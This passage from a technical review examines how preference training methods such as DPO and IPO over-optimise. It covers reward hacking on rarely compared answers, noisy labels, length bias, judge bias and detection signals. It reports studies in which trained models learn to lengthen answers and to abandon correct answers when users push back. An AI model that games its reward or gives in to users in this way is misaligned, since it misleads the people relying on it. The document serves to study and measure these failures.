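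Yan and colleagues also trained the 33-billion-parameter model with IPO. They claim that IPO and similar variants lessen these problems, but their maths scores offer little support for that. IPO got full marks on 30.0% of the problems in one set and 80.5% in the other, compared with 29.9% and 80.2% for DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. They also report that DPO did better than IPO on a poem-writing task.

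## Chance labels on answers the data rarely covers

Unlike answers that nobody compared, answers that appear in only one or two comparisons have labels, but those labels may be wrong by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two kinds of reward hacking that can result. In Type I, training promotes a poor answer that won a rare comparison by chance, and in Type II, it suppresses a good answer that lost one by chance. Both come from poor coverage, where the preference data include too few of the answers that the policy might give.

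Even careful annotators sometimes prefer the worse answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one answer's true reward is 1 higher than another's, people prefer the worse answer with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. With three labels per pair instead of the usual one, a majority vote picks the worse answer about 18% of the time, and with eleven labels about 5%.

### Two propositions about three answers

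Rashidinejad and Tian prove their results for a three-armed bandit, here one prompt with three possible answers, a, b and c. True rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(θ), where θ is that answer's parameter. Each θ also lies between 0 and 1, so no answer can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as another.

The dataset has N comparisons. Each one is between a and b with probability 1 − 1/N, and between a and c with probability 1/N. The chance that c appears exactly once is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is at least 1/e, or about 0.37. If the rewards of a and c differ by 1, the worse of the two wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The probability that c appears exactly once and the worse answer wins is therefore at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 0.10, however large the dataset is.

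The first proposition concerns Type I and covers DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference policy). It states that in some problems of this form, with good coverage of the best answers, there is at least that probability that all three end with an average true reward more than 0.15 below that of the best policy the parameters allow. This holds for any β or τ above zero and any N of at least 2.

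In the second proposition, on Type II, the starting model is already the best policy. With the same probability, training lowers its true reward by more than 0.1. This requires N to be at least 3, and it holds for DPO and SimPO at any β but for IPO only when τ is at most 1.

Rashidinejad and Tian consider their first result stronger than earlier proofs that DPO can fail, some of which needed unbounded rewards or events whose probability shrinks to zero.

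### Drifting away, or failing to improve

Both propositions measure how far a method falls short of the best policy, not the starting model, so a method can fall short in the first one without making the model worse. The proofs use three cases, and in each they give the method the correct parameters for a and b, so it only has to learn c's. The table shows the average true reward at the minimum of each loss.

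| Case | Start | Best | DPO, any β | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uniform start, only a is good, c wins by luck | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2. Best start, a and b are good, c wins by luck | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 3. Best start, only c is good, c loses by luck | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The proof that IPO suffers from Type I uses only the first case, where c's parameter starts at its maximum of 1 and IPO leaves it there at every τ. The policy still improves, from 0.33 to 0.42, because b becomes less likely. It falls short of 0.58 because c won its only comparison, so training never makes c less likely.

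At large τ, even this improvement comes from giving IPO the right parameters for a and b. If IPO had to learn all three parameters at τ = 10, the policy would stay almost uniform, with a reward of about 0.33. The loss would be larger, but only because the policy had learned almost nothing. So IPO does suffer from Type I reward hacking at every τ as Rashidinejad and Tian define the loss, but at large τ this doesn't show that the policy drifts towards bad answers.

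DPO does drift in the second case, raising c's parameter from 0 to 1 at any β and lowering the reward from 0.84 to 0.67. Rashidinejad and Tian don't work out IPO's result here, but it follows from the same set-up. IPO raises the parameter only to 1/(2τ) or 1, whichever is smaller, so a large τ prevents nearly all of the drop in reward.

The third case is similar. IPO lowers c's parameter from 1 to 1 − 1/(2τ), or to 0 if that is negative. The policy loses 0.12 in reward at τ = 1 and about 0.01 at τ = 10. IPO's finite target therefore limits how much one unlucky label can harm a good starting model, while DPO's minimum has no such limit. But small values of τ are common in practice, and at τ = 0.1 IPO does as badly as DPO in all three cases.

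### Why staying close is not the same as distrusting thin data

A large τ holds the policy back on every pair, including those with plenty of evidence. Suppose that two pairs have no answers in common. In one, people have compared the answers thousands of times, and the better answer won 73% of the time. The other has a single label. The margins that minimise each loss are:

| Evidence for the pair | DPO | IPO |
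|---|---|---|
| Thousands of labels, 73% for one answer | 1/β | 0.23/τ |
| One label | infinite | 0.50/τ |

Under both losses, the policy moves further on the pair with less evidence. Changing β or τ rescales the finite margins together, so it can't reverse their order. To correct for thin data, a method would need to account for how many labels, or similar pairs, support each preference. For example, adding one imaginary win for each answer would make the preferred answer's share of wins two-thirds in the pair with a single label. This would reduce IPO's margin for that pair to 0.17/τ but barely change the margin for the other pair.

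For the same reason, a low KL divergence doesn't rule out reward hacking. In the second case, DPO lowers the reward from 0.84 to 0.67 with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.10. In the first case, the policy that DPO and IPO reach has a divergence of 0.08, which is lower than the best policy's 0.12. These values are small partly because the limits on θ keep every policy close to the start. Still, they show that the divergence alone isn't enough to tell a harmful change from a useful one.

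Coverage can be a problem even if the data come from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy away from answers the data rarely cover. If the reference gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the trained policy gives it 0.5, the KL divergence can be as low as 6.2. Yet 10,000 comparisons on that prompt, with both answers drawn from the reference, would include the rare answer only 0.02 times on average.

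The usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed dataset) is pessimism, which means assuming that a poorly covered option is about as bad as the data allow. Pessimism helps in the first two cases, where c is bad, but not in the third, where c is the best answer and the starting model already favours it. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that their pessimistic objective finds the best policy in the Type I cases if its penalty is strong enough, but loses more than 0.2 in the Type II case. Their full method, POWER-DL, therefore also adjusts the labels so that rarely compared pairs have less effect.

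### How far the constructed cases carry over

These datasets are very unlikely to have come from the starting model. In the third case, the starting model gives c a probability of 0.58, so c would appear in about 82% of pairs drawn from it, but c appears in only one of the dataset's N comparisons. Sampling both answers from the starting model would remove this mismatch for any loss. Huang and colleagues assume such sampling in their guarantee for a method based on the chi-squared divergence. But developers often train on existing datasets of answers from other models, where the mismatch is realistic.

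The propositions also describe exact minima. If training averages the loss over the whole dataset, the one comparison involving c contributes only 1/N of the gradient, so c's parameter moves slowly when N is large. Stopping early would leave c near its starting probability, which protects a good starting model in the second and third cases.

What counts as a rare answer is less clear for a language model. Almost every full answer appears only once in the data, but similar pairs act partly as extra labels for one another, so one unlucky label among many similar pairs may do little harm. The three-answer cases apply best to answers that resemble few others in the data.

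Rashidinejad and Tian's benchmark results don't isolate either type of hacking. They trained Llama 3 8B models on prompts from HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, using either existing answers or answers sampled from the starting model. Whether DPO or IPO did better depended on the dataset. If coverage had decided it, the result should have depended on where the answers came from. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, IPO's length-adjusted win rate was about 2 points higher than DPO's in both HelpSteer2 settings. With UltraFeedback, it was 12 points lower with existing answers and 8 points lower with sampled ones.

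### Wrong labels in real datasets

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how well any method can detect a reversed label from one annotation. If labels are as likely to be reversed as not, the method's error rate is at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), even if it knows the true reward difference d. For a difference of 1, that is again 27%. Finding every reversed label among n pairs takes differences of about log n, or 9.2 for 10,000 pairs, which means almost unanimous preferences. Changing the loss adds no information about which labels are reversed, so a method has to get that information from similar pairs or prior assumptions.

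Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work that puts the noise in Anthropic's dialogue preferences above 25%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as the usual range.

Correct labels on similar pairs can offset random errors. Im and Li extend their earlier analysis of short training runs to data with wrong labels. In their setup, prompts form two groups with opposite preferred answers, and each answer is a single token. If the groups are well separated, the policy ranks nearly all new pairs correctly, even at flip rates that approach one half as the number of training pairs grows. When the groups overlap more, the policy needs much more data. The same guarantee covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, so it gives no reason to prefer IPO.

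In theory, wrong labels could hurt IPO less than DPO, because IPO's target is finite, or more, because IPO pulls harder on a pair the more strongly the policy ranks it against its label. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly in *CompassDPO*. They took about 27,000 pairs labelled for safety, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained Pythia-2.8B on the result. They used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the win rate and a separate classifier to identify unsafe answers.

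| Labels reversed | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, IPO | Unsafe answers, DPO | Unsafe answers, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 61.7% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 43.6% | 60.8% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 43.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 42.2% | 69.1% | 68.8% |

IPO shows no clear advantage. Its share of unsafe answers rises less than DPO's, but only because it starts higher, and the two are almost equal when 30% of labels are reversed. The test is also weak because DPO had little gain to lose. Even with clean labels, it raised the Pythia model's win rate by only 4 points from 40.2%. The same recipe raised Llama-3-8B's win rate by 26 points, but the label-reversal test covered only Pythia.

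Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reversed labels according to features of each pair, such as the lengths of its answers. They trained Pythia-1B with DPO and compared its answers with those of the model before DPO. On a dataset called HH_Golden, where preferred and rejected answers differ sharply, reversing 10% of the labels cut the win rate from 87% to 34%, but the policy's implicit reward still ranked 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, reversing 10% of the labels cut the win rate from 67% to 60%. With 40% reversed, the win rate was 64%, even though ranking accuracy had dropped to 52%.

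Accuracy at ranking pairs, which Im and Li's guarantee covers, can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the answers the policy writes. Xu and colleagues did not test IPO, but its finite target offers no obvious protection against this problem. Adding similar pairs would not correct the errors either, because the new pairs would tend to have the same wrong label.

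## Length and other surface features

A policy can learn the wrong thing from a pattern in the labels even when every label is right. Preferred answers tend to be slightly longer than rejected ones, partly because a longer answer can include more useful detail. A policy trained on such pairs can learn to favour length itself and write answers far longer than most in the data.

### How a correlated feature becomes a target

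*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simplified policy, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt. Core features determine which answer people prefer. Spurious features only correlate with preference in the training data. The margin between two answers then has two parts:

h = (change in core weights) · (difference in core features) + (change in spurious weights) · (difference in spurious features)

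The loss depends only on h, so training can reduce the loss by changing either part of h. At the start, every margin is zero and every pair counts equally. Each weight therefore changes in proportion to the average difference in its feature between preferred and rejected answers, whether or not that feature caused the preference.

Length is an easy feature to learn because a language model assigns a probability to stopping after every token. Length also affects the margin directly. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so the same change per token has a larger total effect on a longer answer. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) traces DPO's dependence on length to this sum.

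Limiting the margin, as IPO does, limits length only very loosely. Suppose a model stops with probability 1/80 after each token, so its answers average 80 tokens. Halving that probability doubles the average length and raises the log-probability of each token that continues the answer by about 0.006. It also halves the probability of the final stop in both answers, which cancels in the margin. If the preferred answer is four tokens longer than the rejected one, the margin therefore grows by only about 0.025, compared with IPO's target of 5 at τ = 0.1.

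Summing log-probabilities over tokens doesn't always lead to long answers, though. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) did not find this problem with a different loss that also sums them. *SimPO* (2024) found that averaging over tokens in the SimPO loss shortened answers by up to 25%.

### Answers twice as long

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect of DPO on length in dialogues and in summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers in both datasets were only a few tokens longer:

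| Dataset | Preferred, mean (median) tokens | Rejected, mean (median) tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH dialogues | 79.6 (57) | 75.7 (51) |
| Reddit TL;DR summaries | 37.9 (36) | 35.2 (34) |

One study trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled 256 answers from each policy. On average, DPO's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β gave longer answers. DPO had turned a slight preference for length in the labels into a much stronger one in the policy.

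*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO lengthened the answers of Llama chat models by 10% to 40%. A version of the DPO loss designed to be less sensitive to length produced answers 7.8% to 37.9% shorter than those from standard DPO.

### Charging for each token

To counter the effect, Park and colleagues subtract α|y| from the reward in the penalised objective behind DPO, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The derivation then goes through as before and gives

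−log σ(βh + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

If the preferred answer is longer, the added length term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn. At α = 0.01, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 to the argument of σ, which reduces the pair's initial weight from 0.5β to 0.27β. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73β.

The penalty brought average length much closer to that of the starting model. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogues and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a fairly good result for the penalty, because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

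The length penalty's advantage was larger between policies with the same average length. Policies trained with a small β and a length penalty produced answers about as long as those trained with β = 0.5 and no penalty, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference policy. Raising β can shorten answers, but it also limits useful changes to the policy.

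In one pair of training runs, on dialogues at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked in the same period. Length and KL divergence then kept growing, but the win rate didn't improve further. With a length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and almost half the length.

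In that comparison, the penalty gave better answers at a lower KL divergence, so it did more than move the policy to an earlier point on the same curve. But the comparison covers only one model size and one dataset, and the values of α differ between experiments.

Rafailov and colleagues got less favourable results when they applied the same penalty to Pythia-2.8B on summaries. The win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At low KL divergences, the penalised policy did worse than the ordinary one, although its length-corrected win rates were higher. They suggest that the penalty may even worsen over-optimisation. Length therefore explains only part of the decline, and a policy penalised for length can still exploit other easy features.

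### When the implicit reward follows length

Park and colleagues also found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward on answers the trained policies wrote. They conclude that the implicit reward extrapolates badly beyond the training data, much as an explicit reward model does in the older pipeline.

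Part of this contrast would appear without any learned preference for length. The average log-ratio over the policy's own answers equals the KL divergence, which accumulates token by token. So even a policy that had changed only its word choice would tend to give its longer answers higher implicit rewards. Answers from the dataset don't have this built-in tendency. The doubled length of the answers is better evidence of a learned preference than the regression is.

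Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression on policies of three sizes, using each policy's own answers to held-out prompts:

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = γ|y| + error

They recorded R², the share of the variation that length explains, for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained much more for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and more at every size when the KL divergence was small. They hypothesise that a policy relies more on simple features when its capacity is limited or it must stay close to the reference model.

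The built-in link with length can't easily explain the result at small KL divergences. As a policy gets closer to the reference model, the average log-ratio per token shrinks faster than its random variation, so this link should weaken. Real reliance on length is therefore a more plausible explanation, though R² alone doesn't prove it.

This is compatible with the finding that a larger β gives shorter answers, because R² measures how closely the policy's changes follow length, not how large they are. A policy kept close to the reference model can add few tokens even when length explains much of its small change. A more conservative objective may therefore reduce the total lengthening without making the policy better at separating length from quality.

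### What a finite target does to length

IPO initially learns from the same features as DPO because the two losses behave alike at small margins. The losses later weight the preference pairs differently, but neither contains anything that identifies length as spurious.

A small model makes the comparison concrete. Suppose that length is the only feature the policy can use, and that training adds w to the log-ratio for every token. Let the lengths in the data follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 14 tokens, with preferred answers 2.7 tokens longer on average, as in the Reddit data. The longer answer then wins about 55% of the time. The losses are smallest at

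DPO: w = 2 × 2.7 / (392β)

IPO: w = 2.7 / (2τ × 399)

Here 392 is the variance of the difference in length within a pair, and 399 is the average of its square. If the starting model's answers have the same spread and average 36 tokens, training raises their average length by 196w:

| Loss | Added log-ratio per token, w | Average length after training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.138 | 63 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.034 | 43 |
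| IPO, τ = 0.025 | 0.135 | 63 |
| IPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.338 | 102 |

At equal coefficients, IPO adds about a quarter as many tokens as DPO, but dividing τ by four removes almost all of the difference. At τ = 0.01, IPO's answers become nearly three times as long, even though almost none in the data reach 100 tokens. DPO already has a finite optimum here because shorter answers win 45% of the comparisons, so IPO's guarantee of a finite margin doesn't address the cause of the lengthening.

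A length penalty would address it more directly, and IPO can include one. Subtracting α|y| from IPO's reward changes the target for each pair to

(½ − α(|y_w| − |y_l|)) / τ

With α = 0.01, the target is zero when the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one. If the gap is larger, the target is negative, so training would favour the shorter, rejected answer. A strong penalty can therefore outweigh a real preference for more detail.

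### Measured lengths under IPO

Some studies do measure answer length under IPO. In the summarisation experiments by Grinsztajn and colleagues, summaries from the averaged form grew longer later in training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, report average lengths for answers to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned only on example chats and the other the released Instruct model:

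| Starting model | Preferred and rejected answers in the data | Before training | After DPO | After IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on chats | 269 and 235 | 1,254 | 921 | 675 |
| Instruct | 357 and 366 | 580 | 533 | 546 |

DPO and IPO both shortened answers from both models, so DPO doesn't always make a model more verbose. IPO's answers were 27% shorter than DPO's for one model and 2% longer for the other. The model fine-tuned on chats initially wrote much longer answers than those in its preference data, which may explain why its answers became shorter even though the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones.

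Comparing win rates before and after correcting for length gives indirect evidence of whether a model's responses have become longer. In *VPO*, Cho, Park and Lee (2024) trained two models on SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by votes, and compared them with their starting models. The table shows win rates on SHP prompts.

| Model and method | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
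| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 52.9% | 51.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B, IPO | 50.9% | 49.6% |
| LLaMA-7B, DPO | 42.1% | 28.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, IPO | 48.8% | 42.5% |

For LLaMA-7B, correcting for length lowered DPO's score by 14 points and IPO's by 6, which suggests that DPO's answers benefited more from their length. For Pythia-2.8B, the correction made little difference to either method. DPO's LLaMA-7B policy also lost to its starting model before any correction, so it may have been well past its peak while IPO's was not.

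Neither comparison isolates the effect of the loss on length, since IPO may have lengthened answers less only by moving the policy less. Isolating it would require training DPO and IPO on data with different amounts of length bias and comparing them at equal KL divergence.

### Giving in to the user

The same argument applies to formatting, flattery and a confident tone if they correlate with preference, but showing that training amplifies them requires a controlled experiment. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on a behaviour related to flattery. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?". The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of challenges after which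 a model switched from its correct answer to a wrong one.

One study examined OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters and public training data. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to 13.6% of the challenges and the small one to 0.6%.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Agreement rate |
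|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| More supervised fine-tuning, on the preferred answers | 21.3% |
| DPO on the full preference data | 31.6% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs, with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

Swapping the labels kept the prompts and answers the same, so the direction of the comparison mattered. The swap also lowered the model's accuracy on the full question set from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because the model often failed to choose an option. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that the contrast with the rejected answers added to the effect.

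The behaviour was hard to find in the data. A judge model classified about 6% of preferred answers, and about the same share of rejected ones, as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that another detection method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't reduce it.

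Blank and colleagues explain this by noting that the labels can reflect which model wrote an answer. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best predicts the labels is log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)], where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the first and second models give answer y. This reward favours anything more typical of the first model, including habits unrelated to quality. Across 15 policies trained on answers from different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' agreement rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policies' agreement rates.

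Mixing the sources of the answers should weaken this effect. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that spurious features are more likely when the data comes from a few pairs of models than when it comes from a larger, more varied pool. In the OLMo experiments, the agreement rate was 21.1% after training only on the other half of the data, in which GPT-4.1 chose between answers from 23 models.

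Blank and colleagues also tested six other preference losses, and all of them gave agreement rates at least as high as DPO's. A loss they call IPO had a rate of 42.4%, but this doesn't show that IPO is worse than DPO, because they cite a different method with the same initials and their settings include a coefficient from another loss, CPO, that adds a supervised term. About 27% of the IPO model's replies to challenges also had no readable choice, compared with 6% for DPO, and the reported rates exclude these replies. If they all counted as holding firm, both rates would be roughly 30%.

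## How over-optimisation is detected

Once developers suspect a particular flaw, such as long answers or giving in to the user, they can measure it. But a policy can get worse in ways nobody has thought to measure, so they also need more general signs of over-optimisation. The easiest signs to collect come from the training run, but they are the least reliable.

### Accuracy and loss on held-out pairs

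Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs with a positive margin, meaning that the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. A low value suggests that the policy hasn't learned the preferences, but a high value doesn't show that it writes good answers.

Rafailov and colleagues plotted this accuracy against the win rate for their Pythia models and found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak positive correlation for IPO, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy didn't predict the win rate. Training loss didn't predict it any better under any of the three methods.

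Both measures use answers already in the dataset, whereas the win rate depends on new answers the policy generates. A policy can rank two existing summaries correctly and still generate a third that is worse than either.

The loss is a weak signal in the older RLHF pipeline too. *EvalStop* (2026), which proposes a method for ending failing runs early, tested a rule that stops a run when its loss levels off. The rule caught only 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levelled off at a similar point in both. A detector that used outside evaluations stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs.

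### Ranking accuracy

A related measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one, regardless of the reference policy. The two accuracies disagree when the margin is positive but too small to outweigh the reference's preference for the rejected answer, as in the earlier IPO example. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 20 in log-probability and DPO raises the margin to 15, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, although the loss at β = 0.1 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20. The ranking would change only after the loss fell below 0.13.

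*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets for most of the tuned models it tested. On one of these datasets, four chat models scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% when each log-probability was divided by the answer's length. The researchers also trained three models with DPO. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

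A low ranking accuracy is therefore normal and not a sign of over-optimisation. A rising ranking accuracy can also mislead. During DPO training of Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. The win rate was measured on prompts from the training set, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the fall.

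### Estimating KL divergence from samples

Developers usually estimate how far the policy has moved by sampling answers from it and averaging log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. This average approaches the KL divergence as the number of samples grows, but individual values vary widely. In the earlier three-answer example, where the KL divergence is 0.32, the possible values are 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03. A single sample gives a negative estimate 47% of the time, although the true divergence can't be negative. With 256 samples, the standard error falls to about 0.05.

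Some software avoids negative estimates by adding π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x) − 1 to each value. This term averages zero, so in theory it leaves the estimate unbiased. But the term becomes very large when an answer sampled from the policy has become very unlikely under the policy and is still likely under the reference.

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compared KL estimators on GPT-2, a small model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. Each estimate below uses one sampled answer for each of 512 prompts.

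| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| With the added term | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact divergence at each token | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The last estimator, which the paper introduces, computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in a sampled answer, then adds these up. It never gives a negative estimate, and here it reduced the noise about as much as doubling the number of samples would.

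A precise estimate of the divergence still doesn't show whether the policy has improved. The total also depends on answer length, so it helps to report the divergence per token as well. A total of 20 is 0.5 per token for a 40-token answer but 0.1 per token for a 200-token answer. Lowering the sampling temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, so the answers no longer come from the distribution whose divergence the formula measures. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged.

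### The likelihood of preferred answers

The rough estimate of forward KL divergence used earlier, which is the fall in the log-probability of held-out preferred answers, can be calculated without sampling. But if the reference model doesn't already write answers like these, training may make them more likely, as it did in some of Yan and colleagues' maths runs, and the estimate is then negative.

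Neither a high nor a low likelihood reliably indicates good answers. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, researchers trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with six regularisation settings. They used a reward model to compare the policies' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models. The best results usually came at a middling likelihood. For both model sizes, a curve with a single bend fitted the relation between likelihood and quality with about a quarter less error than a straight line.

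Likelihood also did not reveal changes in the length of the policy's answers. Its correlation with average length was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one, and neither was statistically significant.

### Entropy and the ten likeliest tokens

The same researchers looked for a sign that the likelihood had fallen too far. At each step they took the ten likeliest next tokens and computed the entropy of their probabilities. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose early in training and later fell, and it often turned at about the same time as the quality score. A simplified case with only two possible tokens shows why entropy might do this:

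| Stage | Token from the preferred answer | Another token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Midway | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Later | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

As the preferred answer's token loses probability, entropy first rises, then falls once the other token becomes more likely. The researchers interpret this fall as the point where the policy begins to favour tokens that people don't want. But entropy would follow the same pattern if the new token were better, so a fall is a reason to check the answers but doesn't prove that they are worse.

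Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising as quality fell. The warning sign was a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. If that total drops from 0.99 to 0.95, a 200-token answer will contain about ten tokens from outside the top ten instead of two. The researchers link such drops to random text and unprompted switches of language. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens when sampling, which hides some of this damage.

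The difference between the losses may come from other parts of the set-up. In these experiments, DPO and IPO summed log-probabilities over tokens, while the hinge loss averaged them and used the reference policy only in a separate term. An entropy threshold from one study is hard to reuse in another, because entropy values depend on the base of the logarithm and how many tokens the calculation includes.

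### Win rates and gold reward models

The most direct test is to judge the policy's own answers at several checkpoints. A win rate that peaks and then drops as training continues suggests over-optimisation.

Choosing the highest of many noisy win rates overstates the peak. If 28 checkpoints were equally good and each win rate came from 256 prompts, with independent errors, the highest measured win rate would be about 6 points above the true one, and the next checkpoint would appear worse. Re-evaluating the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this bias.

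With a gold reward model, researchers can judge many more answers and repeat whole training runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) plots gold-model win rates against the square root of the KL divergence for runs with three random seeds. Repeating runs shows how much results vary between them, which judging answers to more prompts cannot show. But a gold reward model, like any reward model, can misjudge unusual answers.

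Gold-model scores are also calculated in more than one way. In the Command R experiments, the score was the sigmoid of the difference in reward, averaged over prompts. A policy whose answer gets 0.2 more reward than the other policy's on every prompt would score 55% on this measure, but its win rate would be 100%.

A length-corrected win rate estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long. The usual method fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdict partly from the difference in length. A corrected win rate far below the raw one is a warning sign of over-optimisation, as with DPO's LLaMA-7B policy. The correction can also remove real quality if answers are longer because they include useful detail. It is less reliable when nearly all the policy's answers are longer than the baseline's, because the regression then has few pairs of similar length to fit.

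### When a judge shares the policy's biases

Most win rates now come from language-model judges, which have their own preferences. *UDA* (2025) compared how judges rated their own answers on Arena-Hard with how other judges rated them. The bias ranged from −38% to +90%, with some judges rating their own answers lower than others did. A judge may also favour its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with independent gold judgments of the same answers.

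A policy that isn't the judge itself can still benefit if a model from the judge's family wrote or labelled its training data, because it may pick up features that the judge likes. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training pairs of Mistral-7B models, one with data from GPT-4o and the other with data from Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged both models. For each model, the paper calculates the percentage by which its win rate from the related judge exceeds its average win rate over both judges. The leakage score is the average of these two percentages.

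| How the related model influenced training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote answers for supervised fine-tuning | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| It labelled pairs for DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

If the average win rate is 50%, a score of 23.6% means the related judge gives a win rate of about 62% and the other judge about 38%. For DPO, the figures would be about 53% and 47%, a small effect that may be only noise on AlpacaEval. But the related models in this test only chose between answers. Many preference datasets also use a strong model's own text as the preferred answer, which could pass on more of its style. The bias also depends on which models are involved, and the fine-tuning score was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges.

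The judges mostly failed to recognise text from their related models. However, a small classifier identified which of three trained models had written each answer with 82% accuracy, so the training data had clearly affected the answers. Style and format explained part of the bias. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

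A judge's bias matters most for detecting over-optimisation when it grows during training. Suppose the true win rate falls from 60% to 55%, while the judge's bias towards the policy rises from 2 to 7 points. The measured win rate stays at 62%, which hides the decline. A second judge from an unrelated model family may reveal it, although both judges can be biased towards long or confident answers.

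### Human raters and unrelated tasks

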